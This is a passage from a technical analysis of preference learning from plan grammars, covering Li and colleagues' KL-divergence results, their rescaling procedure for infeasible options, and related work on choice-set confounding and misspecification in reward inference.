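If the samples match these probabilities exactly, the truncated measure is 0, a perfect score, while the full KL divergence is infinite. Neither number adequately describes a model that is right about the relative appeal of the train and the bus but misses a fifth of the user's trips. The variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, would be 0.2. The hitchhiking model would also get a perfect truncated score, because hitchhiking never appears in the traveller's plans.

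Li and colleagues recognise that their approach works poorly when few plans appear in both samples. They say that the overlap (the number of plans in both samples divided by the number in either) was close to 1 in their experiments. In the bicycle example it would be only 2/3, which would reveal the problem. But they don't give the overlap for each experiment, and because it only counts plans, it can be high even when the distributions differ greatly. If a user has 20 plans and the grammar misses one, the overlap is 0.95, even if the user chooses the missing plan 20% of the time.

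Such a gap is unlikely after enough training. The grammar can parse every training plan, so it can only miss plans that were not in the training set. A plan with a probability of 0.2 has about an 11% chance of being absent from ten training plans, but almost no chance of being absent from 150. The plans a well-trained grammar misses will usually be rare, though in a large domain their combined probability may be significant.

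For this reason, Li and colleagues do not report results for training sets too small to include an example of every or nearly every method in the original grammar. They explain that the divergence would be "artificially close to 0". They also leave these results out of the 2009 version, but there they say the divergence would be infinite. That version defines only the ordinary KL divergence, but both versions report the same numbers, so the 2009 figures probably come from the truncated measure as well.

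Because a grammar gives a probability for any plan, the researchers could easily have accounted for the missing plans by drawing plans from the original grammar alone and calculating the probability of each under the learned grammar. They could then have reported the share of the user's plans that the learned grammar cannot produce, and a divergence for the rest. In the bicycle example, the share would be 20% and the divergence 0.

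### What the program recovered

Li and colleagues report the following divergences. The last column converts each divergence D into an average ratio between a plan's learned and true probabilities, e^(−D). The conversion assumes natural logarithms, though their formula does not specify the base, and applies only to plans that the truncated measure keeps.

| Simulated user | Training plans | Divergence (D) | Learned probability as a share of true probability (geometric mean) |
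|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 15 tasks | Relatively few | At most 0.2 | At least 82% |
| Random, 50 tasks, no recursion, before expectation-maximisation | 500 | 0.818 | 44% |
| The same, after expectation-maximisation | 500 | 0.066 | 94% |
| Logistics (package delivery), 11 tasks | 100 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Gold Miner, 12 tasks | 100 | 0.52 | 59% |

With 15 tasks, more training plans reduced the divergence further, but each addition helped less than the one before. With 50 tasks, fitting the probabilities removed 92% of the divergence.

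A more demanding comparison would have been a program with no hierarchy that counts how often each whole plan occurs. Without recursion, the number of possible plans is finite, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that memorising the training data would eventually bring the divergence to zero. The truncated measure would even give such a program an advantage, because it leaves out any plan the program had not memorised. So the low divergence for 50 tasks shows that the learned grammar reproduces the user's plans, but it isn't strong evidence that the hierarchy helped.

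The number of tasks in the learned grammar is a partial check on memorising. When the original grammar had about 10 tasks, the learned one had 10–20% more, which is only one or two extra tasks. At 50 tasks, it had 60% more, or about 30 extra, which Li and colleagues considered not compact enough in 2009. The program used fewer tasks than the original in Logistics and in Gold Miner, where it used eight instead of twelve.

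The Logistics result is the best of the five, but it comes from a single run. The simulated user was also easy to learn, because it had only four primitive actions and strongly preferred short plans.

In Gold Miner, a robot has to reach gold that lies behind rocks. A laser cannon destroys any rock, but it also destroys gold immediately behind its target. Bombs destroy only soft rocks and leave the gold intact. The simulated user therefore fetches the cannon, shoots a path to the cell next to the gold, and then fetches a bomb to uncover the gold. From 100 plans, the program learned a grammar whose choices are as follows:

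```
goal → S0 goal             0.78
goal → S1 S6               0.22
S1   → S1 S5               0.78
S1   → get laser cannon    0.22
S3   → S3 S0               0.71
S3   → get bomb            0.29
```

S0 means *move*, S5 means *shoot, move*, and S6 means S3 followed by *get gold*. Every plan from this grammar follows the order the user wanted: some number of moves, the cannon, some number of shots with a move after each, the bomb, some more moves, and the gold.

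Since every plan has the same order, the divergence of 0.52 can only come from the numbers of moves and shots. In an actual mine, these would depend mostly on where the rocks and gold are, so the grammar models the user's strategy better than the divergence suggests.

Sampling may also account for some of the 0.52. Li and colleagues note that, with recursion, even two sets of plans from the same grammar have a divergence above zero. This effect could be large for the Gold Miner grammar because it allows so many combinations of moves and shots. Given its probabilities, two samples of 1,200 plans, the size used for random grammars with 12 tasks, would share only about a third of their distinct plans, though these would make up about two thirds of each sample. Unless the samples were much larger, the overlap in Gold Miner cannot have been close to 1, and the measure left out many of the longer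 plans.

### Why recursion makes learning harder

Li and colleagues found consistently higher divergence for recursive grammars than for non-recursive ones. They explain that a finite sample can represent a finite set of plans perfectly, but not an infinite one. A recursive grammar can always generate plans longer than those the program has observed, and the program has to estimate the probabilities of the longer plans from the shorter ones.

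Recursion also multiplies small errors. Suppose a traveller with a day pass takes another ride with probability 0.9 at each opportunity and stops with probability 0.1, but the program learns 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence for a single choice is 0.037. The traveller makes this choice ten times a day on average, so the divergence for the whole day is 0.37.

The learned grammar for Gold Miner is more recursive than the one for Logistics. In Logistics, the recursive method has a probability of only 0.17, so a plan uses the top-level task about 1.5 times on average. In Gold Miner, a plan uses the top-level task about 4.5 times, and there are two other recursive tasks. The same error in each estimated probability would therefore produce a larger total error in Gold Miner.

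*Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) supports this explanation for a different kind of learner, language models, which predict a sequence one symbol at a time. For sequences from a probabilistic grammar, the paper proves that a model's KL divergence from the grammar is a sum of contributions from the grammar's parts. If the model treats a part the same way wherever it occurs, that part's own divergence is weighted by how often it occurs.

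Schulz and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. The models that performed well could handle long sequences, but even they made errors, mainly on deep recursion, where one structure is nested many levels inside others. Such sequences are rare, so these errors have little effect on the average. Similarly, a learned grammar for plans can have a low divergence and still be wrong about an unusually complicated trip.

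### Simulated users and real people

The simulated users in these experiments are plan grammars, the same type of model that the program learns. So for every user, the program could in principle find a grammar that matches the user's plan distribution exactly. The users choose each plan independently of the last, and their preferences never depend on the circumstances. More probable plans are preferred by definition, since a simulated user has no preferences apart from its probabilities.

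This makes the experiments a good test of the algorithm. There would be little point in trying the program on people if it could not recover preferences under these conditions, and the low divergence for most of the simulated users shows that it can. But the experiments do not test whether people's preferences have this form. A plan grammar of this kind cannot represent a preference for trains in Europe and planes elsewhere, and none of the simulated users has a preference like that.

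In their companion paper, Li and colleagues list other ways real users may differ. Users' preferences may change over time or contradict one another. Users may also overlook some options, or choose for reasons an observer cannot see, and the observations may contain errors. A simulated user has none of these problems, so the divergences in the table are best read as results under favourable conditions.

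The hand-written Logistics and Gold Miner grammars bring the test only slightly closer to real users. The researchers expressed their own preferences directly as plan grammars, and the program never observed anyone deliver a package or choose a route. Li and colleagues leave user studies to future work, describing them as important but costly.

For their kitchen tasks, which people demonstrated, Chen and colleagues measured the match with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The average includes everything that appears in either distribution, so the distance stays finite without discarding anything. However, they applied it to how often one action came before another, not to whole plans, and two models can produce the same frequencies while generating different plans.

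That study also had no independent record of what the participants preferred. Chen and colleagues judged each learned hierarchy against 100 plans sampled from their graph of the demonstrations. The close match shows that a plan grammar can reproduce some patterns in people's behaviour. The match would be evidence about their preferences only if the participants did what they preferred.

Li and colleagues also assume that training plans are drawn from the user's preferences, and they concede that this is not very realistic. The simulated users in these experiments can carry out every plan they draw, whereas the graduate student has to walk even when he would prefer another way to travel.

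## Correcting for what the user could not do

In their companion paper, Li and colleagues describe the graduate student as someone who prefers planes but usually travels by car. A program that equates frequency with preference will rank the car first, no matter how many trips it observes.

The 2010 version by Li and colleagues adds the case of someone who has to go to work on weekdays but not at weekends. This person clearly prefers the weekend activities, but the program would favour the weekday activities by 5 to 2 because there are more weekdays.

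Changes in the available options make the student's preferences harder to infer, but they also provide evidence for solving this problem, because the student's choices on the rare funded trips show preferences that can't be seen in the other trips.

To use this evidence, the program needs two things for each trip: the plan the user chose and the feasible set, meaning all the plans that were open to the user. Li and colleagues suggest that an automated planner could generate the feasible set from the user's starting state and goal. The set may be enormous, but the program can ignore plans the user has never chosen in any situation.

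### Why the odds stay the same

Li and colleagues assume that preferences and feasibility are independent. The user has a fixed preference probability for every plan, and an obstacle removes some plans without changing the relative appeal of the rest. The probability of choosing a plan from feasible set F is then:

P(plan | F) = P(plan) / Σ (over plans q in F) P(q)

Suppose a traveller's preference probabilities are 0.5 for the plane, 0.3 for the train and 0.2 for the bus. On a day without flights, the probabilities of the feasible plans, train and bus, sum to 0.5, so the traveller takes the train with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the bus with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Both probabilities have risen, but the odds between train and bus are still 3 to 2.

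This holds for any two plans in any feasible set that contains both, because the total in the denominator is the same for both plans and cancels out:

P(p | F) / P(q | F) = P(p) / P(q)

It is the independence of irrelevant alternatives that Boltzmann rationality also implies. It lets the program compare plans that were never available together, as long as a third plan connects them:

odds(p, r) = odds(p, q) × odds(q, r)

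Once the program has the odds between every pair of plans, it can compute each plan's preference probability as P(p) = 1 / (1 + Σ odds(q, p)), where the sum is over all other plans q.

Li and colleagues give an example with three ways to travel. When plane and train were both possible, the user chose the plane three times and the train once. When train and bike were both possible, the user chose the train five times and the bike once.

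| | Plane | Train | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between plane and train | 3 | 1 | – |
| Choices between train and bike | – | 5 | 1 |
| Total observed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Chained odds | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Preference probability | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The train has the highest raw count, with six trips out of ten, but it was available on all ten trips and the plane on only four. The chained odds rank the plane first and imply that this user would fly 15 times as often as they would cycle if all three were available.

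Chaining multiplies sampling errors as well as odds. If one of the three flights had been a train trip, the odds of plane over bike would have been 5 to 1 instead of 15 to 1.

### Rescaling the observed plans

Li and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure called rescaling, which changes the weight of each observed plan before the program learns a grammar:

1. Group choices from the same or similar situations into a cluster. A plan's weight is the number of times the user chose it, or a tiny positive number, ε, if it was feasible but the user never chose it.
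2. Find two clusters that share at least one plan. For each shared plan, divide its weight in one cluster by its weight in the other, and average these ratios to get a scale factor.
3. Multiply the weights in the other cluster by the scale factor, and copy across any plans that are missing from the cluster being kept. Then delete the other cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no two clusters share a plan.
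5. Learn a separate grammar from each remaining cluster, treating the weights as if they were counts.

In the travel example, the train has weight 5 in one cluster and 1 in the other, so the scale factor is 5. This raises the plane's weight from 3 to 15. The table lists the merged cluster's weights.

With unlimited data, every plan that two clusters share would give the same scale factor. With less data the ratios differ, and averaging them can make the result depend on which cluster the program keeps. Suppose one cluster has weights of 4 for the train, 2 for the bus and 4 for the plane, and another has 2 for the train, 4 for the bus and 4 for the bike. If the program keeps the first cluster, the ratios for the train and bus are 4/2 and 2/4, which average 1.25. The bike's weight rises to 5, so it ranks above the plane. If the program keeps the second cluster, the ratios also average 1.25,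 but the plane's weight rises to 5 and it ranks above the bike. A geometric mean would give a scale factor of 1 in both cases, so the plane and the bike would tie.

The value of ε also matters because if the user often chose a shared plan in one situation but never in the other, the ratio between the plan's weights may be so large that it dominates the average.

Some clusters may have no plans in common. For example, Li and colleagues describe a user who prefers cars to hitchhiking and planes to trains. If the program has observed only these choices, it can't determine whether the user prefers planes to cars. It therefore learns one grammar for cars and hitchhiking and another for planes and trains, and can return "unknown" when comparing a plane with a car.

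The clusters share no plans at this stage, but different grammars may generate the same plan, because a grammar can generate plans that were not in its training data. When several grammars can generate both plans in a question, a majority vote decides the answer. Each grammar votes for the plan with the more probable best parse, and abstains if it cannot parse both plans or gives them equal probability. If the vote is tied, the answer is again "unknown".

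### Scores for pairwise choices

To test rescaling, Li and colleagues again used simulated users with known grammars. This time, they had the learned model predict which of two plans the user would prefer, rather than comparing whole plan distributions. Each prediction scored 1 if it matched the preference under the user's true grammar and −1 if it didn't, while a pair with no prediction scored 0. The final score is the average over all pairs, so guessing would give about 0 and a perfect model would get 1.

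Li and colleagues deliberately made preferred plans less likely to be feasible. For a user whose grammar had *t* tasks, they drew 100*t* plans from the grammar and removed duplicates. Preferred plans tend to appear early in such a list, so they reversed it and gave plans near the top of the reversed list a much higher chance of being feasible. For each observation, they then drew a feasible set of random size, and the simulated user chose from it according to the formula above. Much of the time, the user had to "pick the least evil rather than the greatest good," as they put it.

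These results are for the two users whose grammars the researchers wrote by hand. The error rates follow from the scores. For the rescaled model, its error rates are upper limits because some of the missing points may come from declined questions.

| Simulated user | Training choices | Score without rescaling | Score with rescaling | Wrong without rescaling | Wrong with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
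| Logistics | 550 | 0.342 | 0.847 | 33% | At most 8% |
| Gold Miner | 600 | 0.605 | 0.706 | 20% | At most 15% |

For random users with five tasks, the program without rescaling did slightly worse than chance even after many observations. It learned which plans the user carried out most often, and the researchers had made these mostly the less preferred ones. With rescaling and enough observations, it recovered the users' preferences almost completely.

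The option to decline could have given the rescaled model an unfair advantage, since the program without rescaling always made a choice. Li and colleagues checked this by also scoring a refusal as −1, and the results did not change significantly.

Rescaling helped much less in Gold Miner than in Logistics, partly because the program already did fairly well without it. The simulated user in Gold Miner prefers plans with fewer moves and shots, but the test made longer plans feasible more often. Without rescaling, the program therefore learned from too many long plans and overestimated the probability of repeating moves and shots.

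The program still ranked many pairs correctly despite this error. As with the day pass, each repetition lowers a plan's probability, so a plan grammar cannot rank more repetition above less when everything else is equal. The program therefore ranked the shorter of two otherwise identical plans higher, as the user wanted, even though its training data pointed the other way. For a user who enjoys long walks, the same property would produce wrong rankings, with or without rescaling.

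Recursion also limited the score with rescaling because it makes preferences harder to learn. Random users showed the same pattern. Without rescaling, the program did much better when their grammars were recursive than when they were not, so rescaling had less room to improve the score.

These tests show that rescaling can correct a severe bias when the method's assumptions hold. The simulated users followed the choice formula exactly, and the program had every feasible set without needing a planner to find it.

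### How pooling can restore the bias

The first step of rescaling can go wrong even when every assumption holds. The program treats two situations as similar, and adds their counts together, whenever one feasible set contains the other, but raw counts are misleading in that case.

Suppose a student can always walk or take the bus and occasionally has the use of a car. The student likes walking and the bus equally and likes the car eight times as much as either, so the true odds are 1:1:8. The car is available for 10 trips out of 100, and the choices happen to match the odds exactly:

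| | Walk | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 trips without a car | 45 | 45 | – |
| 10 trips with a car | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Weights after pooling | 46 | 46 | 8 |
| Weights after merging separate clusters | 45 | 45 | 360 |

The program pools the two feasible sets because the larger contains the smaller, and as a result it ranks the car last. If it had kept them as separate clusters, the merging step would have given the right answer. Walking and the bus both have a scale factor of 45, and applying that factor to the car would raise its weight from 8 to 360, restoring the odds of 1:1:8 for walking, the bus and the car.

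The weekday example has the same structure. If the person could also go to work at weekends but never does, the weekday options are a subset of the weekend options. Pooling five days of work with two days of leisure then gives a ratio of 5 to 2 again, which is the bias that rescaling is supposed to remove. The plane, train and bike example does not have this problem because neither of its feasible sets contains the other.

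The high scores for rescaling suggest that pooling did little damage in the experiments, where the feasible sets were random and many were large. But nested sets are common in everyday life, because many constraints remove one option and leave the rest of the list unchanged. Pooling only identical feasible sets would fix the problem. Alternatively, a program could skip clustering and search for the preference probabilities that make all the observed choices together most likely. The result would then also no longer depend on the order of merging.

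### When preferences and options are not independent

Li and colleagues assume that what the user wants and what is possible do not affect each other. They mention an exception in each direction. Under Murphy's law, the plans people want most would be the least likely to be feasible. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour.

Sour grapes, where people come to prefer the options they have, would undermine the correction. Suppose a traveller who can't fly grows fonder of trains and chooses them over the bike 5 to 1. When there is a flight, that fondness fades, and the traveller would take the train only twice as often as the bike. If the traveller chooses the plane over the train 3 to 1, multiplying this by the 5 to 1 odds gives 15 to 1 between plane and bike, but the odds with all three available are only 6 to 1. More data would not help, because there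 is no single set of preference probabilities to recover.

Murphy's law, here the tendency for a user's least preferred plans to be the most feasible, is less of a threat. The researchers built this tendency into their experiments, and rescaling still worked. It doesn't matter why some plans were feasible and others weren't, as long as the program knows the feasible set for each choice and the user's preferences stay fixed.

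It does matter when the data come from people with different preferences. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, illustrate this with people choosing pets. A quarter of them are cat people, who choose a dog with probability 1/4. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog with probability 3/4. Some choices also include a fish, which has no effect on anyone's probability of choosing a dog. But dog people are offered a fish three quarters of the time, and cat people only a quarter of the time:

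| Options | Dog choices in the data | Dog choices if everyone faced these options |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 70% | 62.5% |

In the data, adding a fish seems to make dogs more attractive because the mix of people making the choice changes. Tomlinson and colleagues show that this distortion cannot arise if everyone has the same preferences, or if the options people face do not depend on who they are. One user with stable preferences meets the first condition. Both conditions may fail for a household sharing an account, or for a user whose mood affects their preferences and their options, as when a person who feels like cycling sets aside the whole day for the trip.

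Tomlinson and colleagues also found signs of the problem in two widely used surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Earlier researchers had inferred each person's options from their survey answers. Walking counted as an option if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the person had a licence and the household had a car. Since people who like driving are more likely to have a car, their preferences may affect their options.

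When Tomlinson and colleagues ignored differences between respondents, a model in which the available options alter each other's appeal fitted both surveys much better than one with constant odds. After they accounted for respondents' characteristics, this advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.08 for commuting and 0.36 for shopping). This suggests that much of the apparent departure from constant odds came from pooling different people, although the commuting result is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold to leave some doubt.

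One correction is inverse probability weighting, which divides each choice's weight by the estimated probability that someone with that person's characteristics would face those options. Choices from unlikely sets of options then count for more, as if everyone had received their options at random. The method assumes that every kind of person could have faced every set of options, and that the recorded characteristics account for any link between people and their options.

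Tomlinson and colleagues applied the method to hotel bookings on Expedia and found that price mattered much less than the raw data implied. If the site already shows people hotels that suit them, they can pick the cheapest, which makes them look more concerned with price than they are. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no bookings from randomly chosen lists to test it.

### Plans that are almost the same

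Even if a single user has stable preferences, adding an option similar to an existing one can change the odds between the existing options. For example, a second, identical bus takes passengers from the first bus but not from the train. Debreu raised this objection in 1960, using a Debussy quartet and performances of a Beethoven symphony under two conductors as the options.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested a similar case in *LESS is More* by asking participants to choose a short route around an obstacle from a start to a goal. One group chose between two equally long routes, one on the left of the obstacle and one on the right. The other group chose from those two routes plus two more of the same length on the right.

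| | Share taking the left route |
|---|---|
| Observed with one route on the right | 47.5% |
| Constant odds, three routes on the right | 23% |
| Observed with three routes on the right | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the share that constant odds predict. In the first group, the odds of the left route against the right route were 0.9 to 1. In the second, the odds of the left route against an average right route were about 2.1 to 1.

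Bobu and colleagues propose a model, LESS, that gives a route less weight the more similar routes there are. It predicts that the share on the left will stay at 47.5%, and the observed 41% was not significantly different. But the second group had only 37 people, so the extra routes may still have drawn some people to the right.

Rescaling would turn this effect into an error about other plans. Suppose a traveller likes trains, buses and bikes equally. Offered a train and two almost identical buses, one red and one blue, the traveller first decides between train and bus. Over 100 trips, the traveller takes the train 50 times and each bus 25 times. Offered the red bus or a bike, the traveller chooses each half the time. Multiplying the odds of train over red bus (2 to 1) by the odds of red bus over bike (1 to 1) gives odds of 2 to 1 for the train over the bike, although the traveller likes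 them equally.

A planner that generates every feasible plan will produce many such near-duplicates. Li and colleagues eliminate some of them by reducing each action to its name, so two plans that differ only in the time of a bus become the same plan. But a plan with twelve moves remains separate from one with thirteen, even if the user sees no difference between them.

The same problem affects programs that infer rewards. Bobu and colleagues found that a Boltzmann-rational model learns too little from a demonstration that has many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one. When simulated people chose according to either LESS or the Boltzmann model, the program that assumed the same model inferred their rewards more accurately. In a study where 12 people guided a robot arm, LESS generally gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model from single demonstrations in two of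 the three tasks, but it was less consistent when the researchers combined everyone's demonstrations.

### When the system is wrong about the options

All these corrections depend on knowing what the user's options were. Suppose the student who prefers to fly makes 100 trips, can afford a plane ticket for three of them, and takes the plane all three times. If the planner's input leaves out the student's budget, the planner will list flying as feasible for every trip. The program will then record 97 choices of car over plane and three of plane over car, and rescaling will reproduce the original mistake.

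The line between what a user cannot do and what they prefer not to do is partly a matter of judgement. The student could spend two months' rent on a flight, so one could say that a decision not to fly shows a preference for keeping the money. The distinction would matter less if the model compared plans along with their prices, but Li and colleagues' shortened action names omit prices.

People can also fail to notice an option, like the person who takes a taxi without considering a friend's bicycle. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a shopper notices only the flashier and more expensive of two packs of peanuts, and a robot wrongly concludes that the shopper likes paying more. The shopper's choice set, the options they were choosing between, was smaller than the feasible set.

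Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's choice set. In their simulation, a person demonstrates a path across a grid with patches of lava, always choosing the best path in their real choice set. The robot uses the Boltzmann formula to infer how much the person cares about avoiding lava and saving time, and then plans its own path.

The researchers measured the regret, or value lost, from assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to lead to a better path. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error:

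| Robot's assumed choice set | Where the best option is | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the person's set | In both sets | 0.04 |
| Contains the person's set | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Partly overlaps the person's set | In both sets | −0.001 |
| Contains the person's set | Only in the robot's set | 0.228 |
| Partly overlaps the person's set | Only in the robot's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to the robot's path. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7.

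Those cases arise when the person's demonstration is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. For example, the person may be able to demonstrate only two long paths through lava, and choose the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set leaves out the other path but includes shorter and safer ones, the robot will infer that the person wants to travel as far as possible through as much lava as possible. This complete reversal can't happen when the robot's set contains all the person's options, because the set then includes the path the person rejected.

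Less extreme errors can still do harm. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This single additional path led to a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is zero under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from either set, and each pair of sets must be as likely as the same pair with the person's and robot's sets swapped. Every harmful error then has an equally likely counterpart that helps by the same amount. Real errors are unlikely to balance in this way, because a planner that ignores budgets will always err in the same direction.

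Freedman and colleagues suggest, based on the regret figures, that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone is teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee but controls the joystick so poorly that even their best attempt spills most of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have demonstrated anything, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee. If it assumes their only other options were slightly worse attempts, it will infer that they were trying to keep the cup upright.

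Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when a person always picks the best available demonstration, a robot that overestimates which demonstrations the person could have given can become certain of the wrong reward function. A robot that underestimates these options will at worst learn nothing, because in the extreme case it assumes the person had no alternative, and the demonstration is then no evidence of what they wanted.

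The two papers' results on confidence also differ. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, robots with too large a choice set tended to be underconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey found that such robots were overconfident. Either can happen, depending on which extra options the robot assumes were available. Suppose a traveller takes a train when a bus is also available, and an observer initially thinks the traveller is equally likely to like rail (train worth 1, bus 0) or road (train 0, bus 1). With β = 1, the observer should now put the probability that the traveller likes rail at 73%. If the observer wrongly includes a tram among the options, this falls to 67%, because someone who likes rail could just as well have taken the tram. If the observer wrongly includes a coach instead, it rises to 79%, because the traveller seems to have rejected two road vehicles.

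For the student who cannot afford to fly, it seems better to underestimate the available options than to overestimate them. If the robot wrongly assumes that the student could fly, the best option in its set is one the student doesn't have. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, mean regret was 0.228 in this kind of case and 0.04 when the robot left out some of the person's real options. The difference is small compared with the variation between trials, but it supports Jonnavittula and Losey's advice to underestimate.

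To build a cautious choice set, Jonnavittula and Losey have the robot generate variations on the person's own demonstrations. Some add small random errors, while others simplify the joystick commands or hold them steady for longer. The robot then looks for a reward function under which the real demonstrations score higher than these variations. The researchers tested this with ten students, who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from demonstrating properly. The method estimated the intended rewards more accurately than one that assumed the students could demonstrate anything, and the students rated it more highly.

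The robot can't simply wait for the person to reveal their choice set, because people rarely demonstrate their worst options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5, the chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Underestimating the user's options can lead the system to infer the wrong preference if it updates those options one trip at a time. For example, a traveller might be able to take the train or cycle on each of ten trips, but cycle only once. A system that learns about the bike only when the traveller uses it will record nine trips with no alternative to the train and one on which the traveller chose the bike over the train. It should infer that the traveller prefers the train 9 to 1, but the only recorded comparison favours the bike. To avoid this, the system has to add the bike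 to the earlier trips on which it was feasible.

Economists have also looked for ways to estimate preferences without observing the options people chose from. The method in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) allows any relationship between people's preferences and their choice sets, provided each set has at least a minimum size. It therefore does not need the independence that Li and colleagues assume.

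The system can also present the options itself. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a person repeatedly chooses between two partial paths for a robot. The person may be wrong about what the robot can do, for instance believing that it can pass through a wall and come out on the other side of the grid. In the model, the person judges each path by its rewards so far and the value they expect afterwards, given those beliefs. The paper argues that such choices can reveal the person's goals even when the beliefs are false. Someone watching ordinary trips lacks this advantage, because travellers seldom say which plans they considered.

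## Preferences that a plan grammar misreads or cannot state

A plan grammar cannot express some preferences, so it could get a traveller's preferences wrong even if an observer knew every option the traveller had considered. Li and colleagues give the example of a traveller who prefers trains to planes only in Europe.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

Suppose this traveller makes half their trips in Europe, always by train, and the other half elsewhere, always by plane. The program learns a probability of 0.5 for train and 0.5 for plane. These probabilities match the overall frequencies but predict the mode of the next trip no better than chance.

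A grammar can handle conditions that concern other parts of the same plan. If someone drinks wine at dinner only when taking the train home, one method can combine wine with the train and another can combine juice with the car. A condition on the continent is different because the continent is a fact about the world and does not appear in a sequence of shortened action names.

Li and colleagues point out that the program could use the full details of each action instead of shortening its name, an approach known as grounding. Mike's purchase of a bat from Joe at Walmart for three dollars would then have its own symbol, so the program could learn different preferences for each case.

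Grounding increases the amount of training data the program needs. Between ten cities there are 90 possible journeys, counting each direction separately. With two means of transport, grounding produces 180 symbols instead of two, and the program needs at least one task for each. At ten training plans per task, the rate in Li and colleagues' first experiments, it would need 1,800 trips. Someone who travels 50 times a year would take 36 years to provide them. The program also couldn't use a trip from Paris to Lyon to learn anything about a trip from Paris to Berlin, because it treats their symbols as unrelated.

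Li and colleagues describe shortening and grounding as two extremes of feature selection, the choice of which details to keep, and leave the options in between to future work. Keeping only the means of transport and the continent, recorded as either Europe or elsewhere, would take just four symbols. Rescaling would then put European and other trips in separate clusters, since they would share no plans, and the program would learn a grammar for each. But someone would have to know in advance that the continent was the detail that mattered.

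### Repetition and length

Because each repetition lowers a plan's probability, a plan grammar also cannot represent a walker who would always rather go another mile. It can represent a preference for longer walks up to a fixed limit, for example by giving a three-mile walk one method with probability 0.8 and a one-mile walk another with probability 0.2. But the probabilities of all possible walks must add up to one, so they must eventually fall as the walks get longer. The same is true of any model that treats probability as preference.

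Part of the problem also comes from scoring a plan by its most probable parse. For illustration, take a grammar in which a day consists of two walks, each at least a mile long. After each mile, the walker continues the same walk with probability 0.8. A five-mile day has four parses, because the first walk could be one, two, three or four miles long:

| Miles in the day | Parses | Probability of the best parse | Total probability |
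|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.007 | 0.060 |

Comparing plans by total probability implies that this walker prefers five miles to two. Li and colleagues instead compare plans by their best parse, which always ranks the shortest day highest.

The same arithmetic can penalise a plan for a length that the user did not choose. In the learned Gold Miner grammar, each move before the robot picks up the laser cannon multiplies the plan's probability by 0.78. If the map forces five extra moves, the plan's score falls to 0.78⁵, or 29%, of what it was. After the robot has picked up the bomb, the factor is 0.71, so five extra moves would cut the score to 18%. I calculated these percentages from the published probabilities; they are not experimental results.

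If every feasible plan includes the same five moves, all the scores fall equally and the ranking stays the same, but the ranking can change if only one plan needs them. Suppose a user likes one strategy twice as much as another, but in this mine the preferred strategy takes five more moves before the cannon. Its score falls from 2 to 0.58, compared with 1 for the alternative, so the model recommends the wrong strategy.

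This would be the right recommendation for a user who disliked moving that much, but the factor also reflects the layout of the mine. A factor of 0.78 corresponds to an average of about 3.5 moves before the cannon. If another user had the same preferences but worked in a mine where the average was nine, the program would learn a factor of 0.9, and five extra moves would cut the score only to 59% of its original value.

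### One preference split across many plans

A plan's probability falls as the number of choices grows, but not always as the plan gets longer. A plan with twenty actions can still have probability 1 if each of its tasks has only one method. The effect of choices on probability creates a problem when one kind of plan comes in many versions.

A hypothetical traveller flies on 60% of trips, split evenly among ten airlines, and takes the same bus on the other 40%. Each flight plan has a 6% probability, so a model that equates probability with preference ranks the bus above every flight, by odds of nearly seven to one.

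Whether this is a mistake depends on how the traveller chose. If they compared all eleven plans at once and followed the Boltzmann formula, the bus was their favourite. If they first decided to fly and then picked an airline almost at random, they prefer flying. Both travellers produce the same record, but they would behave differently on a day when only one airline was flying. With constant odds, the first would fly 13% of the time (6 out of 46), while the second, who decides in stages, would still fly 60% of the time. Near-duplicate buses cause the same weakness in rescaling.

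A hierarchy might solve this by splitting *travel* into *fly*, with probability 0.6, and *go by bus*, with probability 0.4, and then splitting *fly* into the ten airlines. Comparing the two methods for *travel* would show that the traveller prefers flying.

But Li and colleagues' program compares whole plans, and its structure hypothesiser has no step for creating this *fly* task. In the published pseudocode, each new task stands for one pair of symbols, and alternatives arise only at the top level or through recursion. The ten airlines would become ten top-level methods, each with a probability of 0.06, and the grammar would not contain the 60% figure.

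Shortening the name of every flight action to *fly* would solve the problem by combining the flights into one plan with a probability of 60%, but the program could not then learn that someone prefers a particular airline. So the level of detail in the action names can determine whether the model ranks the plane or the bus first, even when the traveller behaves the same way.

### Habits, shortcuts and valued steps

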